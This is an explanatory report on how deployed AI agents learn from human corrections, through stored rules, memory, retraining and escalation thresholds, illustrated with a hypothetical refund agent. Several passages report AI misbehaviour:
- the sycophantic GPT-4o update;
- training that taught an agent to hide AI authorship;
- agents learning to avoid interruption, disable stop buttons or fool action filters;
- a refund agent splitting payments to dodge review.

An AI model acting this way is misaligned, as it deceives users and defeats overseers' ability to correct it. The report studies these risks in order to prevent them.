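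In later tasks, TellOnce shows the agent the relevant rules and runs their checks at up to three points: before an action, after the agent produces a file, and before the final reply. It can block the action or prompt the agent to revise. The user's current instructions override stored rules.

This machinery is needed because agents don't reliably follow rules they can see. Zhou and colleagues tested six models on 19 tasks drawn from one programmer's past corrections, with 29 preferences to check. Without any rules, the agents satisfied 31.6% of the preferences. Mem0, a general memory system, raised this to 42.5%. Even with the full list of rules in their context, the agents satisfied only 55.0%, and sometimes an agent repeated a rule in its plan and then failed to carry it out. TellOnce's scoped rules and checks raised the figure to 70.1%. These are one person's preferences, so the percentages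 could be quite different for someone else.

### TellOnce's results

In the main tests, simulated users, each with a hidden profile of preferences, corrected the agent during a learning phase. Zhou and colleagues then froze the stored rules and gave the agent new tasks with no further corrections. One set of tasks came from ClawArena, where an agent works through long scenarios as files and information change, and the other came from travel planning.

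On ClawArena, an agent running GPT-5.6 Luna without memory broke at least one preference in 99.8% of rounds. PGMem, the strongest competing system, reduced that to 73.6%, and TellOnce reduced it to 34.7%. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the agent using TellOnce still broke at least one preference in 68.8% of rounds. In travel planning, the rate was between 12.6% and 14.5% for all three models tested. Task success hardly changed.

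About half of the improvement over PGMem in the ClawArena runs with Luna came from better-written rules alone. When the agent received all of TellOnce's rules as plain text, the violation rate was 54.6%. Selecting the relevant rules lowered it to 49.8%, and the checks accounted for the remaining improvement.

One model, GPT-6 Luna, played the simulated users, ran TellOnce's checks and scored the violations. The checks may therefore have been unusually good at catching what the scorer would count, and human judges might find a smaller gain. The simulated users were also more accurate about when to complain than about what to complain about. When checked against records from five real researchers, they identified the actual preference behind a correction about two-thirds of the time.

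A separate test of scope used 192 instructions with controlled variations in wording. TellOnce rejected all 48 that applied only to the current task, deferred all 24 that were unclear about when they should apply, and kept 113 of the 120 that should last. This is a very good result, but each instruction contained the information needed to classify it correctly, so the test doesn't show how TellOnce handles a reviewer who writes "on this order" but means every order.

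Many rules are also hard to check. In another test, 19 of 31 rules could not be judged reliably from what the system could observe. In the plugins that Zhou and colleagues released, a check that needs interpretation can raise an alert for later but cannot block the agent, so the plugins give users less control than the experiments had.

### Decision Context and who gave the correction

When a shop has several reviewers, they will disagree. *Decision Context* (Vahdat and Vaezipoor, 2026) describes a system that records who made each correction. It groups the corrections a person made in one conversation, and a strong model turns each group into a rule, written as a short command. The same model looks for the point in the record where knowing the rule would have prevented the mistake, and the system stores that point as the rule's trigger.

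The agent receives rules that always apply, such as "include the currency symbol", before it starts. It receives other rules between tool calls, when the situation resembles a rule's stored trigger. For example, a rule about trade accounts would appear just after the refund agent looked up the customer and found a trade account. The system also learns from failed tool calls that nobody commented on.

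If two people's rules conflict, the system follows the rule of whoever is making the request. If that person has no rule on the matter, it follows the one backed by more corrections, and if there is no majority it applies neither. This suits a team of analysts who each have their own assistant, but it works poorly for the shop, where the requests come from customers. The agent would follow the rule of the reviewer who had corrected it most often about shipping, even if the head of customer service had a conflicting rule.

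To test the system, Vahdat and Vaezipoor built DC-Bench, a set of 71 scenarios in financial analysis and customer support. Each scenario contains a record of an agent working on one company, followed by corrections and a test of the agent on a different company. Simulated tools return fixed results so that every memory system receives the same evidence. The scenarios cover nine kinds of behaviour, including exceptions, conditional rules, and corrections that replace earlier ones. GPT-4 graded the output against a checklist, and code checked simpler requirements, such as which tools the agent called.

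| Memory | Average compliance |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| Systems that remember facts (Mem0, Zep) | 12–15% |
| Systems that remember procedures (AWM, Memp) | 34–49% |
| Raw excerpts from past sessions | 55% |
| Decision Context | 95% |

Vahdat and Vaezipoor acknowledge that their team built the benchmark, the grading checklists and the winning system, and adapted the two procedural systems for the comparison. In their table, raw excerpts from old sessions beat both procedural systems, which suggests that those systems were a poor match for the test. Zep supplied an average of four tokens (fragments of words) per query and Mem0 supplied 25, so in this set-up both gave the agent almost nothing to follow. The 95% result is good evidence that the method works on the problems its designers had in mind, but the comparison is much weaker evidence of how far it outperforms other products.

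The earlier versions of the system handled scope poorly. In one scenario that tests for harmful transfer, an agent with no memory did everything right, while three of the four earlier versions scored zero and the other scored 40%. The final version passed that scenario and averaged 96% on the eight scope scenarios, though it scored only 65% on one of them.

### When a stored correction makes the agent worse

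Those tests mostly ask whether the agent follows a correction in cases where it should. Zhang and Lin (2026), in *After the Fix*, asked whether a correction on one task helps with a related one. They took tasks that an agent had failed and had simulated users give feedback until the work was acceptable. Then they gave the agent a second task together with a record of the first, either as it stood after the failure or after the repair. They used 100 pairs of business workflow tasks, and 100 pairs of professional tasks in banking, law and consulting. The professional pairs ran twice, with and without the files from the first task. In all there were 3,300 runs. This is how often the agent succeeded at the second task when it received the full history:

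| Second task | No memory | Failed attempt | Corrected attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business workflows | 42% | 23% | 67% |
| Professional tasks, with earlier files | 44% | 42% | 41% |
| Professional tasks, text only | 47% | 45% | 45% |

The correction clearly helped in the workflows. Much of the benefit came from procedures that stay the same across customers, such as opening a ticket before acting and closing it afterwards. But the rise from 23% to 67% overstates what memory added. Of the 46 tasks that the correction turned from failure into success, the agent could already do 22 with no memory, and the record of the failed attempt had been misleading it.

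The professional tasks show no such benefit, and one of them illustrates why. The new request was for mid-year discounting, which values future income as if it arrives halfway through each year, but the memory described full-year discounting as approved by the user. The agent calculated both and submitted the full-year figure. It passed with no memory and with every version of the uncorrected memory, but failed with every version of the corrected memory. The refund agent could make the same mistake if it read "approved: no shipping refund" from an old case while handling a claim for a broken kettle.

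Zhang and Lin suggest storing each correction with its reason, so that the agent can check whether the reason still holds. When Vahdat and Vaezipoor added a one-sentence justification to each rule, compliance stayed flat or fell slightly, because the model sometimes weighed the reason and overrode the rule. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because DC-Bench mostly rewards following the rule and usually counts an override as a failure, whereas the user in the discounting task needed an override. The shop should at least keep the reason where staff can see it, since they will need it to fix the rule's scope later.

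### Agents obey memories that are wrong

Chen, Bai and Yuille (2026), in *The Compliance Trap*, measured how often agents resist bad advice from memory. They wrote plausible but wrong notes for web-browsing tasks and showed them to five models, none among the strongest now available. On 77 tasks from the WebArena benchmark, the agents' first action followed the wrong note in 63% to 72% of cases. Chen and colleagues traced the paths of two of the models and found that, after a wrong note led them off course, they returned to their original path only 7% to 15% of the time.

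The 77 tasks were ones where memory had already made a difference, which probably inflates the effect, so Chen and colleagues also built 231 tasks without selecting them by outcome. Wrong notes reduced success by between 9.5 and 26 percentage points, and the most capable model lost the most, falling from 32.9% to about 7%. Correct notes raised success by 25 to 31 points. The study shows that agents have trouble telling correct notes from wrong ones, but it can't show how often real memories are this bad, because the wrong notes were written to mislead.

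For one model, a warning to verify before acting removed 17.2 points of the damage but also 11 points of the benefit from correct notes. Chen and colleagues prefer to let the agent try without memory first and bring in the notes only if it fails. That works for a web search, where a failed attempt does little harm. A refund agent cannot try out a payment and take it back, so the warning may well be the better choice for the shop.

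### Where bad rules come from

The notes in that study came from researchers, but in a working system many come from the agent, which summarises its past cases into general lessons. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes how a bad lesson could return after being deleted. Suppose the refund agent concludes that anyone who mentions a fault gets shipping back, and it pays a few dozen claims on that basis. If a reviewer deletes the lesson, the payments are still in the log, and the agent may draw the same conclusion the next time it summarises the log.

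Their remedy is to keep the log but discard each lesson after a single use. This worked better than keeping lessons in all four settings where they compared the two. The largest gap was 54.7% success against 26.7%, on simulated household tasks, and the smallest was 96.0% against 92.7%. These results support being careful with stored lessons, but they don't prove that errors return in the way described. An audit found that lessons derived from suspect ones were often suspect too, but it could not show that one caused the other.

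In another of their tests, on 30 tasks, the agent succeeded 23% of the time with no rules, 40% with useful rules and 20% with wrong ones. The drop from 23% to 20% is about one task, so the clearest result is the improvement from useful rules. These findings are a reason to label which rules a reviewer gave and which the agent worked out for itself. They don't justify discarding corrections from people, which do not depend on the agent's reading of its own log.

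Feedback from the wrong people can also fill a memory with bad lessons. *Your Agent May Misevolve*, a 2025 paper, describes a test of a customer service agent whose memory counts an action as successful if the customer was satisfied. By that measure, refunds succeeded 99.5% of the time and explanations of policy 2% of the time. A customer then asks what the exchange policy is, and the test is whether the agent gives a refund nobody requested.

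*MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) simulated users who reward risky shortcuts and punish cautious answers, and gave the model a memory that already contained misleading entries. After three rounds, DeepSeek-V3.2 gave unsafe answers to 89% of the questions, compared with 81% without the biased feedback. The misleading entries caused most of the harm, and the feedback added to it. This is a reason for the shop to have its agent learn from reviewers' corrections and to keep customer satisfaction scores out of the agent's memory.

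### Reading and undoing a rule

The great advantage of written rules over retraining is that people can find, read and edit them. If the agent starts refusing shipping refunds on broken kettles, a staff member can find the rule that caused it, see that it came from a comment about a coat, and narrow it before the next claim.

But the staff member should make the edit directly, or at least check the file afterwards. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) tested personal agents that had saved claims from users that the agents should have questioned. Telling the agent to edit its notes worked better than taking the claim back in conversation. With one agent, two such requests reduced failures in later chats from 35.3% to 29.9%, but about 75% of the saved claims were still in the notes.

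Rules also get harder to manage as their number grows. When Zhou and colleagues enlarged a library from 47 rules to 497, the share of relevant rules that the system found fell from 93.3% to 80.0%. Anthropic recommends keeping each instruction file under 200 lines because agents follow long files less reliably. It also warns that Claude may choose arbitrarily between two contradictory instructions. A rule that must always hold, like the $100 limit, belongs in the payment software.

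Reviewers cannot edit a rule to cover a case that nobody has thought of. Suppose the shop has settled on "do not refund shipping unless the item is faulty", and its warehouse sends a coat to the wrong address. The customer pays $12 to have it redirected and asks for the money back. The coat is not faulty, so an agent following the rule would refuse, though almost any employee would refund the $12. A reviewer who hears about it can add an exception for warehouse mistakes, but this customer gets the money only if the agent recognises that the rule was not meant for this case, or if someone complains.

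## Retraining an agent on human corrections

Retraining changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that it becomes more likely to do what the reviewer wanted. The weights stay the same when the shop stores a correction as a written rule. After retraining, a correction about a coat that went to the wrong address may also help with a misdelivered kettle, even though nobody wrote a rule covering both. But staff can't edit the weights the way they can edit a rule.

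The simplest kind of training, behavioural cloning, uses no corrections. The shop could take a few thousand claims that its staff handled well and train the agent to predict what the staff did at each step. This method has a weakness that more examples of the same kind do not fix.

### Why good examples are not enough

Suppose a customer has bought two coffee machines and the agent opens the wrong order. The date, price and warranty it reads next all belong to the wrong machine. Staff rarely make this mistake, so the training examples rarely show someone noticing it halfway through a claim and going back. With few examples to follow, the agent is more likely to make a second mistake, which takes it even further from the situations it was trained on.

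Suppose an agent trained to imitate an expert has an error rate of ε in the situations the expert would meet. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) show in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that it can make as many as T²ε mistakes in a task of T steps, because it can make a mistake at any step and each mistake can cause more at up to T later steps. If mistakes had no effect on later steps, the agent would make about Tε of them.

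With 100 steps and an error rate of 1%, Tε is 1 and T²ε is 100, so the agent could in principle get every step wrong, though this is an upper limit and not a forecast. Ross and colleagues also cite a more concrete case, in which each output becomes the next input. The formula for that case gives about 29 mistakes in 100 steps for an agent that looked 99% accurate in testing.

### DAgger

Ross and colleagues' remedy is DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". It collects examples from the situations that the agent gets itself into:

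1. A person does the task, and developers train a first version of the agent on the recording.
2. That version does the task, and the program records every situation it reaches, including the bad ones.
3. The person goes through those situations and marks what they would have done in each.
4. Developers add the new examples to all the earlier ones and train the next version on the whole collection.
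5. They repeat steps 2 to 4 several times and keep the version that does best in a test.

In the early rounds, the person can also take some of the actions. Otherwise, a poor first version of the agent may fill the dataset with situations that a better version would never reach.

For the refund agent, the second round would include the claim with the wrong order open, and the staff member would mark it "go back to the list of orders". The third version would then have an example of recovering from that mistake.

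With DAgger, the agent's mistakes add a penalty of at most about uTε, plus a constant that does not grow with the task length T. Here u is the most that one wrong action can add to the penalty if the expert takes over immediately afterwards, and ε is the error rate in the situations DAgger collected. If u is 1, the main term for our 100-step task drops from 100 to 1.

This depends on several conditions. The expert must be able to recover from the agent's mistakes. Otherwise, u may be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than for plain copying. An expert can easily back out of the wrong order but often can't recover a payment. The agent must also be capable of learning the right action in the messy situations as well as the tidy ones, so an ε of 1% is harder to reach than before. The number of rounds must grow roughly in proportion to uT. Finally, the proof requires the training problem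 to have mathematical properties that large neural networks lack, so DAgger is a sensible method for today's models but comes without a guarantee.

DAgger worked well in Ross and colleagues' experiments. In a racing game, a person demonstrated how to steer, and a simple controller learned to copy them. More laps of demonstration did not help the copying agent, because the laps were similar and rarely showed how to recover from mistakes. With DAgger, the agent stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds of one lap each. In Super Mario Bros., where the expert was a planning program, the copying agent often got stuck right up against obstacles, because the expert always jumped well before reaching them and so never showed what to do from that position.

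The benefit was much smaller in handwriting recognition, where DAgger raised accuracy from 83.6% to 85.5%. In that task, only the previous letter carries over to the next step, so an early mistake does little damage. An agent processing a refund is closer to the racing game, since most of what it reads depends on what it opened earlier.

### Letting the person take over

Step 3 of DAgger is hard for people. In *HG-DAgger*, Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) point out that drivers get no normal feedback from the wheel if they have to supply steering commands while the car follows the agent's. If control switches between the two at random, the steering seems to lag, the driver overcorrects, and the examples get worse. Letting a half-trained agent drive a real car is also dangerous.

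In HG-DAgger ("human-gated" DAgger), the agent drives until a person judges that it is in an unsafe situation. The person then takes full control, drives back to safety, and returns control to the agent. Only these recoveries become new training examples.

Kelly and colleagues tested HG-DAgger on weaving between parked cars. They first trained an agent on 10,000 examples of ordinary driving, then improved it over five rounds of up to 2,000 examples each. On a real car with simulated obstacles, the HG-DAgger agent had no collisions and never left the road. The DAgger agent had one collision and left the road once, while the copying agent had one collision and left the road six times. These counts are small, and Kelly and colleagues treat them as a reason for more testing. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than the alternatives, which is better evidence.

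Kelly and colleagues also used the takeovers to set a threshold for disagreement within the agent, which consisted of several neural networks. They measured how much the networks disagreed each time the person stepped in, and averaged the last quarter of these measurements. In simulation, an agent that started in a situation with disagreement above the threshold collided 12 times as often per metre as one that started below it. They suggest that a future system could hand control to a person when disagreement reaches the threshold.

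HG-DAgger needs a person who can spot danger and react quickly, as Kelly and colleagues acknowledge. It would suit a reviewer who works through claims alongside the refund agent and takes over before it pays. It would not have helped with the database that a coding agent deleted in nine seconds. It also collects no training data from mistakes the person misses.

### Turning the next message into training

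Most users of an AI agent will not label situations for it, as DAgger requires of an expert, or take over from it, as HG-DAgger requires, but they do react to its work. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that trains an agent on whatever message it receives next. Like DAgger, the system learns from situations that the agent itself reached.

Suppose the refund agent proposes to pay for a broken coffee machine and the reviewer replies, "you should have checked the warranty first". A second model, the judge, reads the proposal and the reply and votes several times on whether the reply suggests that the agent did well (+1), badly (−1) or neither (0). The majority vote becomes the score, which is presumably −1 here. Training on this score makes the whole response less likely, but does not identify which part was wrong.

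The judge therefore also decides whether the reply contains a useful correction. If so, it condenses the correction into a short hint, such as "check the warranty before proposing a refund". The system adds the hint to the agent's original prompt and has the same model recalculate how likely each token in its earlier response is. If the hint makes a token more likely, training makes the agent more likely to choose that token in future, even without the hint.

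The size of each change depends on the difference between two logarithms:

log(probability with the hint) − log(probability without the hint)

Suppose the response began "I will now" and the next word was "pay". If the hint lowered the probability of "pay" from 50% to 5%, the difference in log probability is about −2.3. If the next word was "check" instead, and the hint raised its probability from 4% to 60%, the difference is about +2.7. In the main tests, the system capped these differences at −1 and +1 so that one extreme token could not dominate the update. It also gave more weight to tokens the agent was already likely to choose.

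The final update adds the training signal from the score to the one from the hint. Scores are available far more often, since a reply like "thanks, looks good" can be scored but contains no correction. A hint, however, contains much more information. When the judge produces several hints, the system picks the one that least changes the agent's list of likely tokens. In a test with a larger model, learning took about 16 sessions instead of 12 when the system picked hints at random.

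Wang and colleagues tested this on three simulated users with school maths tasks. A student wanted homework answers that did not look AI-written, a teaching assistant wanted detailed grading, and a teacher wanted friendly comments. The researchers counted how many sessions it took before the agent's first response met the user's preference three times in a row.

| Method | One model shared by all three users | A separate model for each |
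|---|---|---|
| Score and hint | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Score only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Hint only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Mem0 (stored memories) | 14.5 | 15.1 |
| Cognee (stored memories) | 14.9 | 15.1 |

Using both signals clearly worked better than using either alone. Retraining beat stored memories only when the three users shared a model. When the student had a separate model, retraining needed 19.2 sessions, while the memory system Mem0 needed 13.4.

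The preferences were also very simple. The teaching assistant was satisfied once the grading reached 100 tokens, and the teacher looked for phrases such as "well done!". A one-line rule could express preferences like these, so the test does not show whether retraining can teach the judgement that rules leave out. The three users never disagreed about the same task either. In the shop, if two reviewers disagreed about shipping, their corrections would push the same weights in opposite directions, and the weights do not record which reviewer made which correction.

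### One attempt and one piece of feedback

Feedback on a finished task has a different limitation. If a reviewer rejects a report, the agent learns that this attempt was poor but doesn't see a better one. Tan, Li and colleagues try to solve this in *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (2026) by letting the agent practise afterwards.

The system saves a copy of the agent's working files before each task. After the user gives feedback, it restores the copy and has the agent attempt the task seven more times when the computer is free. A frozen copy of the original model, rather than a person, reviews these attempts. It writes a checklist based on the task, the first attempt and the user's feedback, then grades each new attempt against it. Training makes the attempts that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely.

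The grades are often too generous, but generosity shared by all attempts does not affect how they compare. If every attempt gets ten extra points, the average also rises by ten, so each attempt stays the same distance from it. It matters more that the grader ranks the attempts correctly. Tan and colleagues show that the extra attempts are worthwhile if the best of them beats a single attempt, on average, by more than twice the largest grading error left after removing the shared bias.

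They tested the method on 1,800 research tasks and 2,000 office tasks, with a small model and simulated users. The gains below are over the same agent without learning, in points out of 100, averaged over the whole run.

| Method | Research tasks | Office tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra attempts | +10.7 | +4.5 |
| Training on the single attempt | +5.6 | −0.4 |
| Retrieving past successes (CASCADE) | +2.5 | +0.9 |
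| Writing reusable skills (EvoSkill) | −1.1 | −6.5 |

On 200 new research tasks, the average score rose from 21.3 to 41.2. Performance on general tests hardly changed, so the agent kept its other abilities. In shorter runs, the method still helped when half the feedback was missing, and when up to 80% of it was misleading. This is reassuring if reviewers are careless, but it also suggests that much of the improvement comes from the task description and the grader, and less from the user.

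The refund agent could use this approach to retry looking up orders and drafting a decision in a copy of the shop's system. But it could not find out how the customer would have answered a different email, because the copy has no customer in it.

### Retraining on live use

Both of those systems learned from simulated users, but Cursor has trained on real ones. *Position* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026), a paper arguing that deployed agents should keep learning, describes how the company updates Cursor Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. The training method needs users' reactions to the current version, because reactions to an older one no longer give an accurate update. Cursor therefore releases a new version, collects reactions and trains again every 1.5 to 2 hours.

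Behdin and colleagues report that the trained version showed 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If both are relative changes, programmers accepted almost exactly as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01), so the improvement was mostly in withholding suggestions they didn't want.

This method suits code suggestions unusually well because programmers react within seconds, can easily ignore a bad suggestion, and produce hundreds of millions of reactions a day. A company that handles two thousand claims a week would wait much longer for enough data, and each bad version of its agent would make mistaken payouts in the meantime. Acceptance also measures only what a programmer wanted at that moment, so a suggestion that introduces a bug still counts as a success if the programmer accepts it.

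### Silence is not approval

Developers who train an agent on live use can reinforce its mistakes if they treat every action nobody objected to as a good example. Suppose the refund agent pays 1,000 small refunds in a month, and a reviewer checks 50 at random and corrects 5. If the other 950 have the same error rate, about 95 of them are also wrong. A developer who counts the unchecked refunds as approved would train the agent on 5 corrections and about 95 mistakes labelled as correct.

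HG-DAgger avoids this by collecting examples only while a person is in control. The shop could similarly train only on claims that a person read, including the 45 that the reviewer checked and left unchanged.

Users' reactions are ambiguous too. OpenClaw-RL treats a repeated request as a sign of dissatisfaction, but people also ask again because they have changed their minds. The Claude Code data showed that some people interrupt an agent because it has already helped them enough, so a system that scored every interruption as −1 would sometimes penalise the agent for being helpful.

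### When users reward what pleases them

People can also give clear feedback that rewards the wrong behaviour. The best-documented case is an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

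OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and helpfulness. For this update it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

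Before release, OpenAI's standard tests gave good results, but none of the tests it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model, though some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and released the model, which it later called the wrong decision.

The trial could hardly have caught the problem, because it measured much the same thing as the training. OpenAI judges such trials by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. If users reward flattery during training, they will probably reward it in the trial too. The testers were useful because they judged the model by a different standard.

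It is less certain how much the thumbs ratings contributed. OpenAI presents its explanation as an early assessment of several changes that acted together, and says a thumbs-down usually does mean something went wrong. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. In a comment quoted in *GPT 4o sycophancy post mortem*, Ryan Lowe, formerly of OpenAI, goes further and considers any use of thumbs-up data risky. That seems too strict for an agent rated by trained staff, but about right for one rated by the customers who want the refunds.

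A busy reviewer may approve a short, confident write-up more readily than one that lists three doubts about the claim. If approvals are the reward, the agent will learn to leave out the doubts. In a more extreme case, the simulated student in OpenClaw-RL wanted homework that didn't look AI-written, and training taught the agent to hide its part in the work.

### Can people tell whether their feedback helped?

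One safeguard is to ask the person who gave the corrections whether the new version is better. *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) tested how well people can answer. In the study, 280 participants watched an agent collect coloured balls on a small board while avoiding lava. In each of five rounds, a participant marked the moves they disagreed with, and the system switched to whichever of several ready-made agents best matched the corrections. The participant then decided whether to keep the new agent.

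The updates often didn't help. In a group that received every update automatically, performance improved 74% of the time on the board where the person had given feedback, but only 65% of the time across 18 different boards.

One group compared the old and new agents on the same board they had just corrected. When the update had not improved the agent overall, only 42.0% of their choices were right, which is worse than chance. Another group compared the two agents on a board where the agents' scores differed most, and 72.7% of their choices were right. Yet the first group rated the demonstration as more helpful for seeing the effect of their feedback. They could see that the agent had fixed the mistake they pointed out, but not what it now did worse elsewhere.

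This was a simple game with no real retraining, and the participants were not experts. Solomon and colleagues could pick the most revealing board only because they knew the true score on every board. A shop has no such scores, but it could run the old and new versions of the refund agent on a few hundred past claims and show reviewers the ones where they disagree. If the new version handles shipping on coats correctly but now refuses to refund shipping on broken kettles, the kettle claims would be among those shown.

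### How training can teach an agent to avoid interruptions

A learning agent may adapt to being interrupted, because interruptions change the results of its actions. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors for a reward of 0.6 or fetch boxes from outside for a reward of 1. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it in, so it gets nothing. Fetching a box therefore earns 0.5 on average, less than sorting, and the robot learns to stay inside, although the person only wanted to keep it dry. A more capable agent might learn to disable the stop button instead.

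Orseau and Armstrong wanted agents to learn to act as if nobody would ever interrupt them again. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) defines this property, called safe interruptibility, to mean that once an agent has trained enough, its learned behaviour should be worth the same whether or not people could interrupt it during training.

Some learning methods already have this property. Q-learning and Sarsa, two classic methods, both keep an estimate of the total future reward from each action in each situation. After every step they update that estimate using the reward just received and the value of what comes next. The difference is in how they value what comes next:

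- Q-learning uses the best action available in the new situation: reward + γ × (value of the best next action).
- Sarsa uses the action the agent actually takes there: reward + γ × (value of the actual next action).

The factor γ reduces the weight of later rewards. When a person forces the robot to shut down, the shutdown is its actual next action, so Sarsa lowers its estimate of the value of going outside. Q-learning still uses the value of fetching the box, because that remains the best action the robot could have taken.

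Orseau and Armstrong prove the point with a small example. One action gives a reward of 0.9 at every step and never leads to an interruption. The other gives a reward of 1, but leads to a situation where a person may force a move that gives no reward. With a discount factor γ of 0.5, the first action is worth 1.8 in total and the second is worth 2 without interruptions, so Q-learning settles on the second. But if interruptions happen at least half the time, the second action is worth no more than 1.75, so Sarsa settles on the first. One small change makes Sarsa safe to interrupt: updating on the action the agent would have chosen instead of the one it was forced to take.

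The proof for Q-learning assumes a finite number of situations, all of which the agent can reach and keeps revisiting. It also assumes that interruptions aren't certain from the start, because otherwise the agent would never learn what happens without them.

In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) extended the analysis to other ways of overriding an agent, such as blocking certain actions. Methods that simply search for whatever behaviour brings the most reward did worst. They favour behaviour that avoids the override, such as hiding from the overseer, and behaviour that only looks acceptable to whoever is checking. Langlois and Everitt mention an experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which an agent learned to produce inputs that fooled the filter meant to block its bad actions. Ignoring overrides has a drawback too, because an agent that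 learns as if its actions always work will not learn to avoid damaging itself.

The guarantee does not cover today's language-model agents. OpenClaw-RL, Tan and colleagues' method and Cursor Tab all adjust the model directly towards behaviour that scored well, and Orseau and Armstrong left open whether methods of that general kind can be made safe. These methods probably most resemble the reward-seeking group that came out worst in Langlois and Everitt's analysis. Developers should therefore avoid rewarding such agents for evading review, although none of this proves that the agents would learn to do so.

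The shop could easily accidentally train its refund agent to avoid human review. If the shop rewarded the agent for each claim closed, claims above $100 would earn less reward on average, because they wait for approval and reviewers reject some of them. The agent might learn to offer $99 for a $130 coat, or to split the payment in two. Leaving out the cases reviewers stopped would not solve this, since Orseau and Armstrong warn that removing interrupted runs is also likely to bias the training. A better approach is to train on what the reviewer did after stepping in, as HG-DAgger does, and to make sure that waiting for a person never reduces the agent's reward.

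## How an agent weighs acting against asking

Even an agent that loses nothing by waiting for a person has to decide when to wait. If the refund agent asked about every claim, the staff would be back to processing refunds themselves, but if it never asked, the shop would pay for every wrong guess the agent made. The right escalation threshold lies between these extremes and depends on how much staff time a question takes and how much harm a mistake does.

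### The basic rule

Suppose a question costs the shop c, which is mostly a reviewer's time, and a wrong action costs w. Let p be the chance that the agent's decision is right. If the agent acts, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so acting costs (1 − p)w on average. Asking costs c either way. The agent should act only when

(1 − p)w ≤ c, or equivalently p ≥ 1 − c/w.

Suppose an answer from a reviewer costs $5 and a wrong refund costs $50. The agent should act without asking only if its probability of being right is above 1 − 5/50 = 0.9. If it is 85% likely to be right about a kettle refund, acting costs 0.15 × $50 = $7.50 on average. Asking costs $5, so the agent should ask.

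The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs. It is 0.75 if a mistake costs four times as much as a question, and 0.98 if it costs fifty times as much. If a mistake costs no more than a question, the agent should never ask. A shop that uses one threshold for all its refunds will therefore get some of them wrong, because the threshold should be 0.75 with $20 at stake and about 0.95 with $95 at stake.

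The rule also needs p to be calibrated, meaning that the agent's confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose the agent overrates itself by 0.1. It estimates 0.95 for the kettle when the true probability is 0.85, so it clears the threshold and pays. This costs $7.50 on average, $2.50 more than asking. In effect, the agent is using a threshold of 0.8 instead of 0.9. Underrating also loses money, because an agent that is 95% likely to be right but estimates 85% will spend $5 on a question to avoid an average loss of $2.50. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove more generally that no other threshold has a lower expected cost, and that a constant bias in p, in either direction, costs more the larger it is.

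An agent's estimates need to separate easy claims from hard ones as well as being calibrated on average, as Shaikh (2026) points out in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*. An agent that gives every claim an 80% chance of being right, and is right on 80% of them, is perfectly calibrated. But if it acts alone only when its estimate is at least 90%, it will send every claim to a person, including the easy ones. Shaikh recommends the Brier score, the average squared gap between the estimate and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), because it penalises both poor calibration and a failure to separate easy claims from hard ones.

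### What the rule leaves out

The rule assumes that the reviewer is always right. If the reviewer is right with probability q, asking costs c + (1 − q)w on average, and the threshold drops to q − c/w. With reviewers who are right 95% of the time, the shop's threshold falls from 0.9 to 0.85, and acting on the kettle has the same expected cost as asking about it. Slow answers can also cost the shop future sales, since a customer who waits a week for $45 may shop elsewhere next time. The shop should include this expected loss in c, which will be higher when reviewers have a long queue.

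On the other hand, one answer can help with many later claims. If the agent is 95% sure how to count the thirty days, under the rule it should act, because a guess costs $2.50 on average and a question costs $5. An agent that considers each claim separately will therefore never ask. But if the same question comes up in ten claims before anyone checks, and the agent guesses the same way each time, guessing costs $25 on average, while asking once and saving the answer costs $5.

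Some actions should go to a person however confident the agent is. The shop's hold on refunds above $100 works this way. It is hard to estimate w when the request may be fraud, and the shop may want a named employee to answer for the decision. The rule also relies on the agent's own estimate of p, so it offers no protection when that estimate is badly wrong.

### Horvitz and learning to defer

The idea of computing when to ask is much older than language models. Eric Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) gives twelve principles for software that shares work with its user. They include weighing the benefits and drawbacks of acting under uncertainty, and asking the user about important doubts without bothering them needlessly.

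Horvitz's example is LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that read an email when the user opened it and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. LookOut did nothing if the probability was low, asked the user if it was in the middle, and opened the calendar and filled in an appointment if it was high. It had one threshold between doing nothing and asking and another between asking and acting, each at the point where the two options had equal expected value. These thresholds could change with the situation. An unwanted calendar window does more harm when the user is deep in other work, so the program should then require a higher probability before it acts. LookOut also timed its offers of help to the length of the message, because people wanted to finish reading before they accepted help.

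Later research let the software learn when to hand over. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, train a classifier to make predictions and a "rejector" to decide whether the classifier or a human expert should answer. The method uses samples of the expert's decisions, so the rejector can learn where that expert is strong. In the formula above, this amounts to letting q vary from case to case. If the shop's reviewers were good at warranty terms but poor at judging photographs of damage, the rejector could learn to send them the warranty questions and leave the photographs to the agent, even if the agent were equally unsure about both.

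### KnowNo and conformal prediction

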